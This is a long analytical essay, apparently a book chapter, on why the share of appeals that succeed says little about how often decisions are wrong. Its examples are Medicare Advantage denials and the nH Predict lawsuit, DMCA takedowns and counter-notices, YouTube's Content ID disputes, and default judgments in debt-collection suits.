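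Since March 2026, insurers in several federal programmes have had to publish the share of appeals that succeed, but not the number they receive. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 results for the largest insurers. They overturned 67 per cent of the standard (non-urgent) denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in the private plans that run Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the marketplace. An insurer that overturned 67 out of 100 appeals would publish the same figure as one that overturned 67,000 out of 100,000. Without knowing how many denials people appealed, nobody can calculate even a lower bound on the share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal.

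The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure of 67 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7 per cent. It covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its enrolment instead of by its number of appeals. The fall therefore does not show that appeals became harder to win.

A high reversal rate is also hard to interpret. In Medicare Advantage in 2025, Centene overturned more than 90 per cent of the denials that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40 per cent. Centene may have made worse initial decisions, or it may have been more willing to admit mistakes. An insurer that rejected every appeal unread would have a reversal rate of zero. Insurers' willingness to reverse denials may also explain part of the difference between the three programmes. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the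 insurer upholds on appeal, and KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully.

This weakens the assumption behind the bounds that insurers reverse only wrong denials and uphold only sound ones. An insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time because the doctor has since sent a missing document. It may also give in because losing before the independent body would lower its plan's official quality rating. KFF points out that if few patients appeal, an insurer may do better to give in to those who do, whatever the merits. Reversals made for these reasons would reduce the lower bound. Some upheld denials must also be wrong, since the insurer is judging itself, and counting those would raise the lower bound. Without the assumption, the error rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

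### Why appealed cases differ from the rest

Denials that people appeal can differ from those they don't, a problem called *selection*. Treating the reversal rate on appeal as the error rate for all denials therefore requires assuming that the unappealed denials were wrong just as often.

The next table shows four ways 1,000 denials could produce the Medicare Advantage figures of 93 successful appeals and 22 failed ones. It keeps the assumption that appeals are always decided correctly.

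| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.0% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 18.6% | 4.4% |
| 809 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 950 | 9.8% | 44.0% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where people appeal correct and wrong denials equally often. In the first row, patients and doctors are very good at recognizing mistakes, and appeals correct nearly all of them. In the last row, most people who were wrongly denied give up, while many who were correctly denied appeal. The public figures are the same in both rows, even though the safeguard works well in the first and has more or less failed in the last.

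The classic treatment of selection, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, concerns lawsuits. Each side estimates how a court would rule. When the facts clearly favor one side, the estimates agree, and both sides save money by settling. Trials therefore come mainly from close cases, in which each side can reasonably think it will win. Priest and Klein argued that if both sides have equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, regardless of how many people with disputes deserve to win. If one side has more at stake, it settles its weak cases and wins more than half of those that remain, as Galanter's car manufacturers did.

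The prediction of 50 per cent does not apply to a first appeal against an insurer. The insurer does not negotiate before it sends a denial, so the clear cases have not yet dropped out, and only the patient's side chooses which ones to pursue. But the general lesson still applies, and the insurer can begin selecting cases later. *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against the insurer Humana, records the plaintiffs' allegation that Humana agrees to pay when a patient gets as far as an administrative law judge, so that no case reaches the Medicare Appeals Council, the final stage of the appeals process. If that is true, we could learn nothing from the Council's decisions about how Humana normally treats its patients.

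If patients and doctors appeal the strongest cases first, reversal rates should fall as appeal rates rise. For care after a hospital stay, reversal rates do fall, from 95 per cent for skilled nursing to 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, where patients appealed twice as often. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization for only a few services, and its 2022 results fit the pattern less consistently. Patients and suppliers appealed 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent. But for certain hospital outpatient services, they appealed less often than for ambulance transport (6.6 per cent) and also won less often (22.2 per cent).

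The share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed rose by half between 2019 and 2024, and insurers still overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials every year. The additional appeals were apparently not much weaker than the earlier ones, which suggests that there were more good cases among the unchallenged denials. This isn't strong evidence, since services differ in many ways and insurers changed their practices over the period.

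Commentators often overlook this problem. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an American Medical Association article, Henry infers that many patients went without necessary care they would likely have received on appeal. HHS OIG is more careful, saying only that the 95 per cent rate shows that some refusals were wrong and "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The concern is justified, because the true error rate in skilled nursing could be as low as 17 per cent only if every patient with a wrongful refusal appealed, including people who were confused, alone or just out of surgery. That is hard to believe, but it doesn't mean the true rate was anywhere near 95 per cent.

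### The 2022 audit

Choosing cases at random avoids this selection problem. The same inspector general had done so a few years earlier, in HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). According to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*, the auditors randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019, and could use 247 of them. The sample was drawn without regard to whether the patient had appealed. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of the cases.

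The auditors found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports an estimated 1,631 such requests among nearly 12,300 denials that week. At that rate, these insurers would have wrongly refused nearly 85,000 requests in a year.

In the same year, insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the denials that people appealed. Using that share as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it by a factor of about six. The audit was also far more precise than the appeal figures. A simple random sample of 247 has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, whereas the roughly 470,000 appeals of 2024 leave a range of 89 points for the possible error rate.

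Comparing the audit with the 2019 appeals also gives a rough idea of how well the safeguard worked. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials that year and won at least 80 per cent of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6 per cent of all denials. If every reversal corrected an error of the kind the auditors were looking for, patients and doctors would have appealed a little under half of the 13 per cent of denials that were wrong, and only about 2 per cent of the correct ones. Appeals would then have separated wrong denials from correct ones well, roughly as Shavell hoped, but left about half of the victims without a remedy.

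Alternatively, many successful appeals may have just supplied a missing document. In that case, the auditors would not necessarily have counted the original denials as errors, and appeals would have corrected far fewer than half of the actual errors. Choosing between these readings would require knowing which of the audited patients appealed.

The audit also covered only one week, more than seven years ago, and combined all services. Since insurers treat different services very differently, the error rate in skilled nursing could be much higher than the 13 per cent average. Auditors judging from a file can also be wrong. The audit is still the best basis anyone has for estimating how often Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refuse care. An up-to-date version limited to skilled nursing would show how often they wrongly refuse that service, which the 95 per cent reversal rate does not.

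### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over AI in health insurance centres on the confusion between reversal and error. In November 2023, the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

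The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which added living patients to the case, alleges that the tool predicts a discharge date by comparing each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, disciplined those who did not, and cut off payment even when the patient's own doctors disagreed. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. In the earlier formula for what errors cost a decision-maker, they are alleging that UnitedHealth relied on a very low *u*.

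Neither of the plaintiffs' numbers supports the claim they use it for. They say, "upon information and belief", that insurers or judges reverse more than 90 per cent of appealed denials, and treat this as proof that the tool is inaccurate. The 0.2 per cent appeal rate comes from an earlier KFF study of marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often, and for skilled nursing admissions the rate in June 2024 was 90 times as high. If both of the plaintiffs' numbers were right, the formula would put the error rate between 0.2 and 99.98 per cent.

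The inspector general's later figures are better evidence against naviHealth, though not against the tool in particular. The company processed half of the requests for skilled nursing admission that the inspector general examined. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. But these figures cover admissions, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns ending stays early, and they do not separate decisions that involved nH Predict from those that did not.

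The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. Patients whose insurer stops paying for a nursing stay can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews these decisions for Medicare. By the plaintiffs' account, Glennette Kell, who had injured her leg in a fall, won such an appeal on 27 September 2023. UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before, and it sent another on 5 October. The same reviewer rejected her next appeal and then upheld that decision. She paid about $10,000 for her care. After further surgery in November, she went home without applying for more care because she expected another refusal. Two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Chester Perry, also lost appeals to an independent reviewer. These losses count against the idea that nine in ten denials were obviously wrong, though they don't prove that the denials were right.

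Kell's account also illustrates that a high reversal rate can hide how little patients gain from winning an appeal. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's policy was to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal, so that the patient had to start again. If so, a patient who won might get only a few days of care, and the appeal would still count as a success in the statistics.

UnitedHealth denies all of this. In 2023 a spokesman told Brown (2023), a reporter for the *Wisconsin Law Journal*, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. In 2025 the company repeated that its medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*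 (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the error rate, the staff targets and the repeated denials, and says the plaintiffs' reversal figure appears to describe the whole market and not its own plans.

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict is accurate or how UnitedHealth used it. The main decision so far is the February *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), on the company's request to dismiss the case. Medicare patients normally have to complete every stage of appeal before they can sue. The judge excused the plaintiffs from this requirement, reasoning that further appeals would be futile. He also held that federal Medicare law displaced most of their claims, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support a claim if true, and does not decide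 whether they are true.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted part of the plaintiffs' request for UnitedHealthcare's records. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the set of documents the company must hand over as expansive. These records could show things that appeal statistics cannot, such as how often the company's decisions matched the tool's prediction, including for patients who never complained.

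By September 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named plaintiffs. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave them until 14 October to disclose their experts. In mid-October the latest major filing in Georgetown Law's tracker for the case was another scheduling order, from 18 September.

In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers paid for individual review of their claims and did not get it, so everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance. On that theory, UnitedHealth could owe money even to customers who never appealed a denial, so it would no longer benefit from a low appeal rate. The same September order allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence against this theory based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with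 a regulator.

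## Copyright takedowns and the counter-notice

Unlike a health insurer that refuses a claim, a company that removes a video after a copyright complaint often has not decided whether the video infringes. The person who posted it can object afterwards. American law has provided a formal way to do so, the counter-notice, since 1998, but on most sites hardly anyone uses it.

The procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A website that hosts other people's uploads could be liable for every infringing one. The Act therefore gives a *safe harbour*, or immunity from damages, to a host that promptly removes material once a copyright owner complains. The procedure has five steps.

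1. The copyright owner or an agent sends the host a *notice*, which identifies the copied work and the upload and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
2. The host removes the upload and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a *counter-notice*. In it she states, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake. She gives her name, address and telephone number, and consents to the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
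4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant, address included.
5. The claimant has ten business days to sue. If it does, the upload stays down while the case lasts. If it doesn't, the host restores the upload 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice.

No judge looks at the dispute unless the claimant sues, and the user loses at least two weeks even if nobody contests her counter-notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) gives the example of John McCain's presidential campaign, which lost several commercials from YouTube in October 2008, weeks before the election.

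### What each side risks

| | Sender of a notice | User who sends a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Swears under penalty of perjury | That it may act for the copyright owner | That she believes the removal was a mistake |
| Gets | Removal, within minutes on some large sites | Restoration after 10 to 14 business days |
| Owes for a false statement | Proven losses, if it knew the statement was false | Proven losses, if she knew the statement was false |
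| Other exposure | Very little | A copyright lawsuit, with damages of up to $150,000 per work |

Once a user files a counter-notice, the claimant can keep the upload down only by suing. The counter-notice also gives the claimant the user's address. Any liability for infringement comes from the upload itself, not the counter-notice. But the user may be relying on *fair use*, the exception that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. If the claimant sues, the user would have to argue fair use in court, which can cost far more than the video is worth.

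Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. Claims under it have occasionally succeeded. In 2004 a court held that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had violated it by using copyright notices to suppress embarrassing material.

The best-known case, *Lenz v. Universal*, shows how little section 512(f) usually requires of senders. Universal Music had complained to YouTube about a mother's home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that they need only honestly believe the use is unauthorized, even if that belief is unreasonable. A careless but sincere sender is therefore fairly safe from liability. The providers that Urban and colleagues interviewed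 considered 512(f) lawsuits too slow, too expensive and too hard to win.

Some dishonest senders exploit the burden of contesting a takedown. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’*, an investigation by a network of reporters, describes a man who used false copyright claims to get a news outlet's YouTube channel removed, then offered to withdraw them for $380 a video. He evidently expected some victims to pay rather than contest the claims.

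Hosts also have an interest in removing material. A host that wrongly leaves something up may lose its immunity, while a user whose material is wrongly taken down can rarely do anything about it, because many hosts reserve the right in their terms of service not to restore it. One provider, which has a board to review borderline notices, described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Four of the services in the study complied with every removal request.

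### How many notices were wrong

Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million made over six months of 2013, nearly all of them to Google's web search, and reviewers checked each one by hand. In 4.2 per cent, the targeted material clearly did not match the work it had allegedly copied, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests over the whole period. In 28.4 per cent, reviewers had reason to question whether the request was valid. The most common problem was failure to meet the law's formal requirements, such as identifying the work properly (15.4 per cent), followed by possible fair use (7.3 per cent).

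A second sample covered 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses. Of these, 70.2 per cent were doubtful, but the share was 36.8 per cent without the requests from one person in Sweden. She had sent more than half of the sample, usually to complain about defamation or harassment rather than copyright. These requests affected ordinary people more directly, since about 40 per cent of them concerned social media, personal websites or blogs.

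Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticises these figures because Google helped pay for the research, which Urban and colleagues disclose, and because the study treats clerical mistakes like abuse. The second objection has some force. A notice that fails to name the song properly may still lead to the removal of a pirate copy, so the 4.2 per cent figure is a better guide to serious error than the 28.4 per cent figure. The critique also objects that nobody did a full fair use analysis, which the study acknowledges.

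A host with good reason to comply with doubtful notices will have a high compliance rate whether or not the notices are accurate, so it makes less sense for the critique to cite Google's 97 per cent compliance rate against the study.

Some flawed requests also remove nothing. Google told Urban and colleagues that it had rejected more than 40 per cent of the image-search requests. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, many of them for pages that Google had never listed, so there was no removal to appeal. In December 2026 Van der Sar, in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, found that Google had never listed most of the pages reported by November's busiest sender.

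### Why so few people objected

For the other part of their study, Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 online services and six major senders of notices. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices.

The respondents gave several reasons. Users know little about copyright and can't judge their chances. The language of a typical notice frightens them, and so does the thought of facing a film studio's lawyers. Some have reason to hide their address. One provider described cases in which allegedly abusive men had filed complaints against their former wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. Several services were reluctant to encourage counter-notices even against plainly invalid claims, because this might lead a user into a lawsuit she could not afford.

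The risk of a lawsuit also deters the wrong people. In two years, one sender sent Google nearly 9,000 notices and received seven counter-notices. Two arose from the sender's own administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites, which knew the sender would never sue them there. An American amateur with a good case has more to fear from an American court than a foreign pirate does, so the risk of a lawsuit can hardly filter out weak cases as Shavell had in mind.

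Urban and colleagues did not interview anyone who had received a notice, which they say limits what they can report about such people. Nova Southeastern University compares their evidence about users' fears to hearsay and offers two other reasons why users might not file a counter-notice: they may find it easier to post the material again, and many who believe fair use protects them are wrong. Both are plausible. The services also had their own view to promote, since they dislike a law that makes them choose between users and copyright owners. Still, the loss of anonymity and the exposure to a lawsuit are in the statute, so the evidence for them does not depend on the interviews.

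A later study, *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024), analysed 135 videos in which creators discussed copyright enforcement on YouTube. The creators complained of false claims that ignored fair use or served ulterior motives. The sample probably underrepresents creators who stayed silent out of fear, since everyone in it had spoken publicly.

A more basic limitation is that the study's samples came from search engines, which the counter-notice rules don't cover and which have no duty to tell a website's owner that they have removed a link. The people affected often could not have known about the removal, let alone contested it. The interviews about counter-notices mostly concerned hosts, but the study did not measure how many notices to hosts were wrong, so it can't show what share of wrongful removals by hosts went unchallenged. Finding out would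 take an audit of removals, or an experiment like Fiala and Husovec's, in which the researchers know which removals are mistaken.

### Content ID and its private disputes

YouTube publishes better figures than most hosts, but almost all of them cover a private system that runs alongside the legal one. A few thousand approved rightsholders, such as record labels and film studios, supply copies of their works to *Content ID*, which compares new uploads with them. When it finds a match, it follows the rightsholder's standing instructions to block the video, track its audience or give the rightsholder the video's advertising revenue. Rightsholders took the revenue in more than 90 per cent of cases in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

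An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute has none of the legal force of a counter-notice. The dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. If the claimant doesn't reply, the claim lapses. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request.

Only that request brings the matter under section 512. If the video comes down, the channel receives a *copyright strike*, and three strikes end the channel. The uploader can respond to the takedown with a counter-notice.

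According to TorrentFreak's totals for 2025, Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed 12.84 million of them, or 0.51 per cent, and 67.42 per cent of the disputes ended in their favour. Uploaders who appealed won 75 per cent of the time. Legal notices sent through YouTube's public webform led to far fewer removals, but uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of those removals, filing just over 267,000 counter-notices.

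YouTube's copyright transparency report for July to December 2023 counts Content ID claims at every stage. The table shows these counts as rates per million claims.

| Stage reached | Per million claims |
|---|---|
| Uploader disputed or appealed | 4,207 |
| Dispute failed | 1,383 |
| Uploader appealed | 176 |
| Appeal failed | 81 |
| YouTube removed the video | 13 |
| Uploader sent a counter-notice | 3 |

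Just over half of the appeals came from uploaders who had skipped the first stage, which YouTube allows for some blocked videos. Of the uploaders who lost a dispute, 94 per cent went no further. In 2025 only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit.

### What a low dispute rate means

In its 2023 report, YouTube acknowledges that disputes are rare but says its process offers "real recourse" to those who use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that in its first report, on early 2021, YouTube treated the low dispute rate as evidence that errors were few.

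EFF thinks the rate reflects fear. A dispute can lead to a formal notice, which can lead to a strike, and a video-maker who accumulates strikes can lose the channel. Professional video-makers have no other site with a comparable audience, so they accept the claim. One music reviewer told EFF they accepted every claim to avoid months of argument, even though they lost most or all of the direct income from the videos.

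If every YouTube claim that an uploader defeated was wrong, at least 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent, were wrong in 2025. As with the insurance denials, YouTube's totals don't show how many of the 99.49 per cent that nobody disputed were wrong.

Even the 0.35 per cent is uncertain, because an uploader also wins when the claimant fails to reply. Such a win is a *default decision*, made because one side did not take part and without anyone examining the merits. In Berkowitz's small study of 29 disputed claims, rightsholders approved eight disputes and let the other 21 expire. A rightsholder may ignore a dispute because its claim was wrong, or because the video earns too little to justify a reply.

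In the table, removal followed only about three in every thousand disputes and appeals, so a first dispute rarely brought the strike that creators fear. Creators may overestimate the risk, or they may reasonably refuse to take even a small risk with their livelihood.

An uploader faces a strike when a claimant answers an appeal with a removal request, but may then have seven days to withdraw and avoid it. In 84 per cent of failed appeals, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. We would expect this if EFF's account is right, but also if these uploaders had weak cases and found that the claimant was serious.

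Testing Content ID directly is more informative. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded various musical works and recordings to YouTube and compared the system's response with each work's copyright status. The software generally recognized the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because ownership information was incomplete or unverified. Content ID doesn't require rightsholders to enter the date when a copyright expires, so it can keep claiming a work after that date.

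The researchers chose what to upload, so this doesn't mean that half of all claims are wrong. Suppose the system flags half of the music uploads it should leave alone and 80 per cent of the rest. If it should leave 1 per cent of music uploads alone, 0.6 per cent of its claims are wrong, and if it should leave 10 per cent alone, 6.5 per cent are wrong. On these assumptions, errors would be as rare as disputes only if fewer than 1 per cent of music uploads should be left alone. Nobody has published the true proportion, but traditional songs, works whose copyright has expired and musicians' own recordings all count towards it. YouTube could estimate the error rate by having experts examine a random sample of undisputed claims.

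Arnórsson and colleagues say that the main way of correcting such mistakes in practice is for users to dispute them. That makes the low usage rate matter more, because a single invalid file in Content ID can, by YouTube's own account, affect thousands of videos. A news channel once supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and its claims hit everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA, which had made it. An uploader who wins a dispute is sure of freeing only her own video, but YouTube also has a team that looks for bad files without waiting for a complaint, and when it removes one, every claim based on that file disappears.

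### Why people use the formal route more

A counter-notice is harder to file than a Content ID dispute and carries more legal risk, yet in 2025 uploaders contested webform removals about 19 times as often as Content ID claims. This seems to contradict the idea that people use a safeguard less when it is harder or riskier to invoke.

Higher stakes are the obvious explanation. A Content ID claim usually takes advertising revenue from one video, whereas a webform removal takes down the video and puts a strike on the channel. Fear of losing a channel can also discourage Content ID disputes while encouraging counter-notices. An uploader who disputes a Content ID claim risks a strike if the challenge goes badly. By the time she can send a counter-notice, she usually already has the strike, and a successful counter-notice removes it.

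Some direct evidence supports this. One service told Urban and colleagues that its users typically ignored their first two strikes but became much more eager to send counter-notices after the third, which would close their account.

But the stakes can't be the whole explanation. YouTube has two other tools for legal removals, both with restricted access: the Enterprise Webform and the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a creator's videos. These tools also take videos down, but in late 2023 people contested their removals at a different rate from those made through the public webform.

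| Type of claim | Challenged by uploaders | Requests YouTube rejected as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID | 0.4% | Not comparable |
| Enterprise Webform | 1.5% | 0.00% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 1.8% | 0.96% |
| Public webform | 7.5% | 6.17% |

Differences in stakes could explain why the challenge rate is about four times as high for the two restricted tools as for Content ID. The further jump for the public webform probably has more to do with who sends the notices. The webform attracts so much detected abuse that it probably lets more undetected abuse through as well. The detected abuse can't have led to counter-notices, because YouTube rejected those requests and removed nothing. In addition, the Match Tool looks for copies of whole videos, and people who upload those seldom have much of a defence.

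YouTube checks each counter-notice before forwarding it to the claimant, and it forwarded only 21.4 per cent of those it received about removals from late 2023. Some of those it rejected lacked a legally required detail, such as an address. Others gave a reason that is not a valid defence, such as having credited the copyright owner. If YouTube forwarded the same share for the webform, about 1.6 per cent of webform removals led to a counter-notice that the claimant saw, which is still about four times the dispute rate for Content ID.

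YouTube is also an unusual host. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* described its counter-notice rates for early 2021, including 5.2 per cent for the webform, as very high compared with other hosts. It attributed them partly to an easier filing process and to users who know more about copyright. The rate has nearly doubled since then, so section 512 does not inevitably lead to the near-absence of counter-notices that Urban and colleagues found elsewhere.

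YouTube can also reject a valid objection. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that in October of that year, Media Nov Records claimed Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Media Nov fills YouTube with AI-generated videos and sells a tool for filing takedowns automatically. YouTube removed the video, gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov ignored her messages but dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

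## Legal defences that require a lawyer

When a copyright claimant answers a counter-notice by suing, the uploader becomes a defendant. Before the suit, the uploader could decide whether to object and roughly when. Now the claimant has chosen the timing, the court and the sum, and the uploader has a few weeks to reply. If she does not, the court can give the claimant a default judgment without examining whether the claim is true. Failing to reply can therefore bring about a decision against her, whereas failing to appeal leaves in place a decision that somebody has already made on some evidence, however poor.

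Failing to raise a good defence is expensive, yet many defendants who have one pay the claim instead of contesting it. In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyer, so a defendant can win and still spend more on legal fees than the plaintiff was asking for.

### Settling a case one would probably win

Suppose a film studio demands $15,000 from a critic who used clips from its film in a video review. She has a 90 per cent chance of persuading a court that this was fair use, and would owe $30,000 if she failed. On average, she does better to settle when

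*S* < *c* + (1 − *p*)*J*

where *S* is the settlement on offer, *c* is the cost of defending the case, *p* is her chance of winning and *J* is what she would owe if she lost.

In the American Intellectual Property Law Association's regular survey of its members, *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025), the median cost of a copyright case with less than $1 million at stake was $8,750 through the opening stage, $105,000 through discovery (when the two sides exchange evidence), and $125,000 through trial and any appeal. Fair use depends on the facts, so courts often decide it only after discovery, after the parties have spent most of this money.

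If the critic fights to the end, she can expect to spend $128,000, of which only $3,000 reflects the risk of losing. The strength of her case therefore hardly affects how much it is worth paying to settle. Even if she were certain to win, she would save money by paying any demand below $125,000.

These medians are rough, since only 34 lawyers supplied copyright figures and the mean cost through trial was $234,300. The median fell from $550,000 in 2018 to $193,000 in 2022 and $125,000 in 2024. Lawyers' average hourly rate rose by 25 per cent between 2022 and 2024, so lower rates can't explain the latest drop. A change in who answered the survey, or in which cases they had in mind, is at least as likely an explanation as a real fall in costs. Even the lowest of these figures is more than eight times what the studio wants.

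American copyright law leaves fee-shifting to the judge, so the critic can't count on it. The table shows her average cost of fighting, with and without fee-shifting, if the case goes to trial and if a judge decides it at the opening stage. It assumes that the studio spends as much as she does.

| | Each side pays its own costs | Loser pays both sides' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Case goes to trial | $128,000 | $28,000 |
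| Judge decides at the opening stage | $11,750 | $4,750 |

If she can settle for $15,000, she should do so in both cells of the top row and fight in both cells of the bottom row. Fee-shifting alone does not make fighting worthwhile, because a 10 per cent chance of paying for two sets of lawyers is too large a risk. She would need to be about 95 per cent sure of winning, and she would also need $125,000 to spend before recovering any of it.

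She might suspect a bluff, because the studio would be spending $125,000 for a one-in-ten chance of collecting $30,000, which no sensible one-time plaintiff would do. If the offer stayed open, she could pay $8,750 to get through the opening stage and see whether the studio gave up. This would be worth trying if she thought the chance of that was above 58 per cent. But a studio that sends hundreds of such demands may carry out an unprofitable threat to make everyone else more likely to pay. She can't know how often it does so, because settlements leave little public record.

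### Debt collection

Most people sued by debt collectors never reach the point of considering a settlement. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reported that fewer than 10 per cent of American defendants in debt cases between 2010 and 2019 had a lawyer, compared with nearly all plaintiffs. Where data existed, courts resolved more than 70 per cent of the suits by default judgment.

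If anything, legal representation has become rarer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) puts the share of defendants with a lawyer below 4 per cent. Debt Collection Lab's *California*, which covers 295,206 lawsuits from July 2022 onwards, reports that 1.7 per cent had one and that 55.6 per cent of cases ended in default judgments. The default rate is a share of all suits, some of which may still have been open, so it may not be a sign of progress.

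Defendants usually have to file a formal written answer to avoid a default. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms’ Impact* (2023) found that only 8.8 per cent of defendants in California did so in cases from 2009 to 2020. Some people may not recognise the plaintiff, because companies known as debt buyers purchase old debts from the original lenders and sue in their own names. A person who once had a department store card may never have heard of LVNV Funding, a debt buyer that filed 23 per cent of all debt suits in 2025 in the four states with data.

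Defendants with lawyers win or settle more often, but they may also have had better cases or more money to begin with. Only an experiment that assigned legal help at random could separate the lawyer's effect from those differences.

Many of the people who don't reply presumably owe the money, and for them a lawyer would be another expense. It is hard to say how many don't owe it. The most careful check comes from Connecticut, where court rules require a debt buyer to show that it owns the debt. In *More Paper in Connecticut*, Aneja, Byeon and colleagues (2024) drew 88 debt-buyer suits at random from the state's small claims court in 2021 and 2022 and looked for the required documents. None of the suits had all of them. All but one lacked the original contract, and in 74 per cent the sworn statement did not properly list the debt's previous owners. The debt buyer won a default judgment in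 most of these cases, although the rules forbade it.

These results mean that in nearly every case the court could not have known whether the company was suing the right person for the right amount. They do not give an error rate, because a debt can be real even if the contract is missing. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Debt collectors too often lack sufficient documentation to prove ownership of debt* found successful defences in only 1 per cent of Californian cases, but these are no better a guide to errors than successful insurance appeals are.

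Connecticut's document rule was meant to be an automatic safeguard, so the court should have refused judgment whether or not the defendant appeared. Apparently nobody checked, and the defendant, the only person with a reason to complain, was absent. A similar 2014 rule in the state's superior court, which handles larger claims, did somewhat better. Aneja and colleagues estimate that it cut debt buyers' filings by about ten a quarter relative to those of original lenders, and made debt buyers less likely to seek court orders to seize money. It had no significant effect on the share of cases that ended in default.

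Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require similar documents and oblige courts to verify them. The laws' effect will depend on whether someone reads the files. Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI to help with this. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in preliminary evaluations, reviewers using the AI made 53 per cent fewer errors and took a third less time than reviewers without it.

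After a default, California law still protects some of the debtor's wages and savings from collectors, but in practice only if the debtor files a claim with the court. A woman in Michigan lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

### Lawsuits that aim to silence

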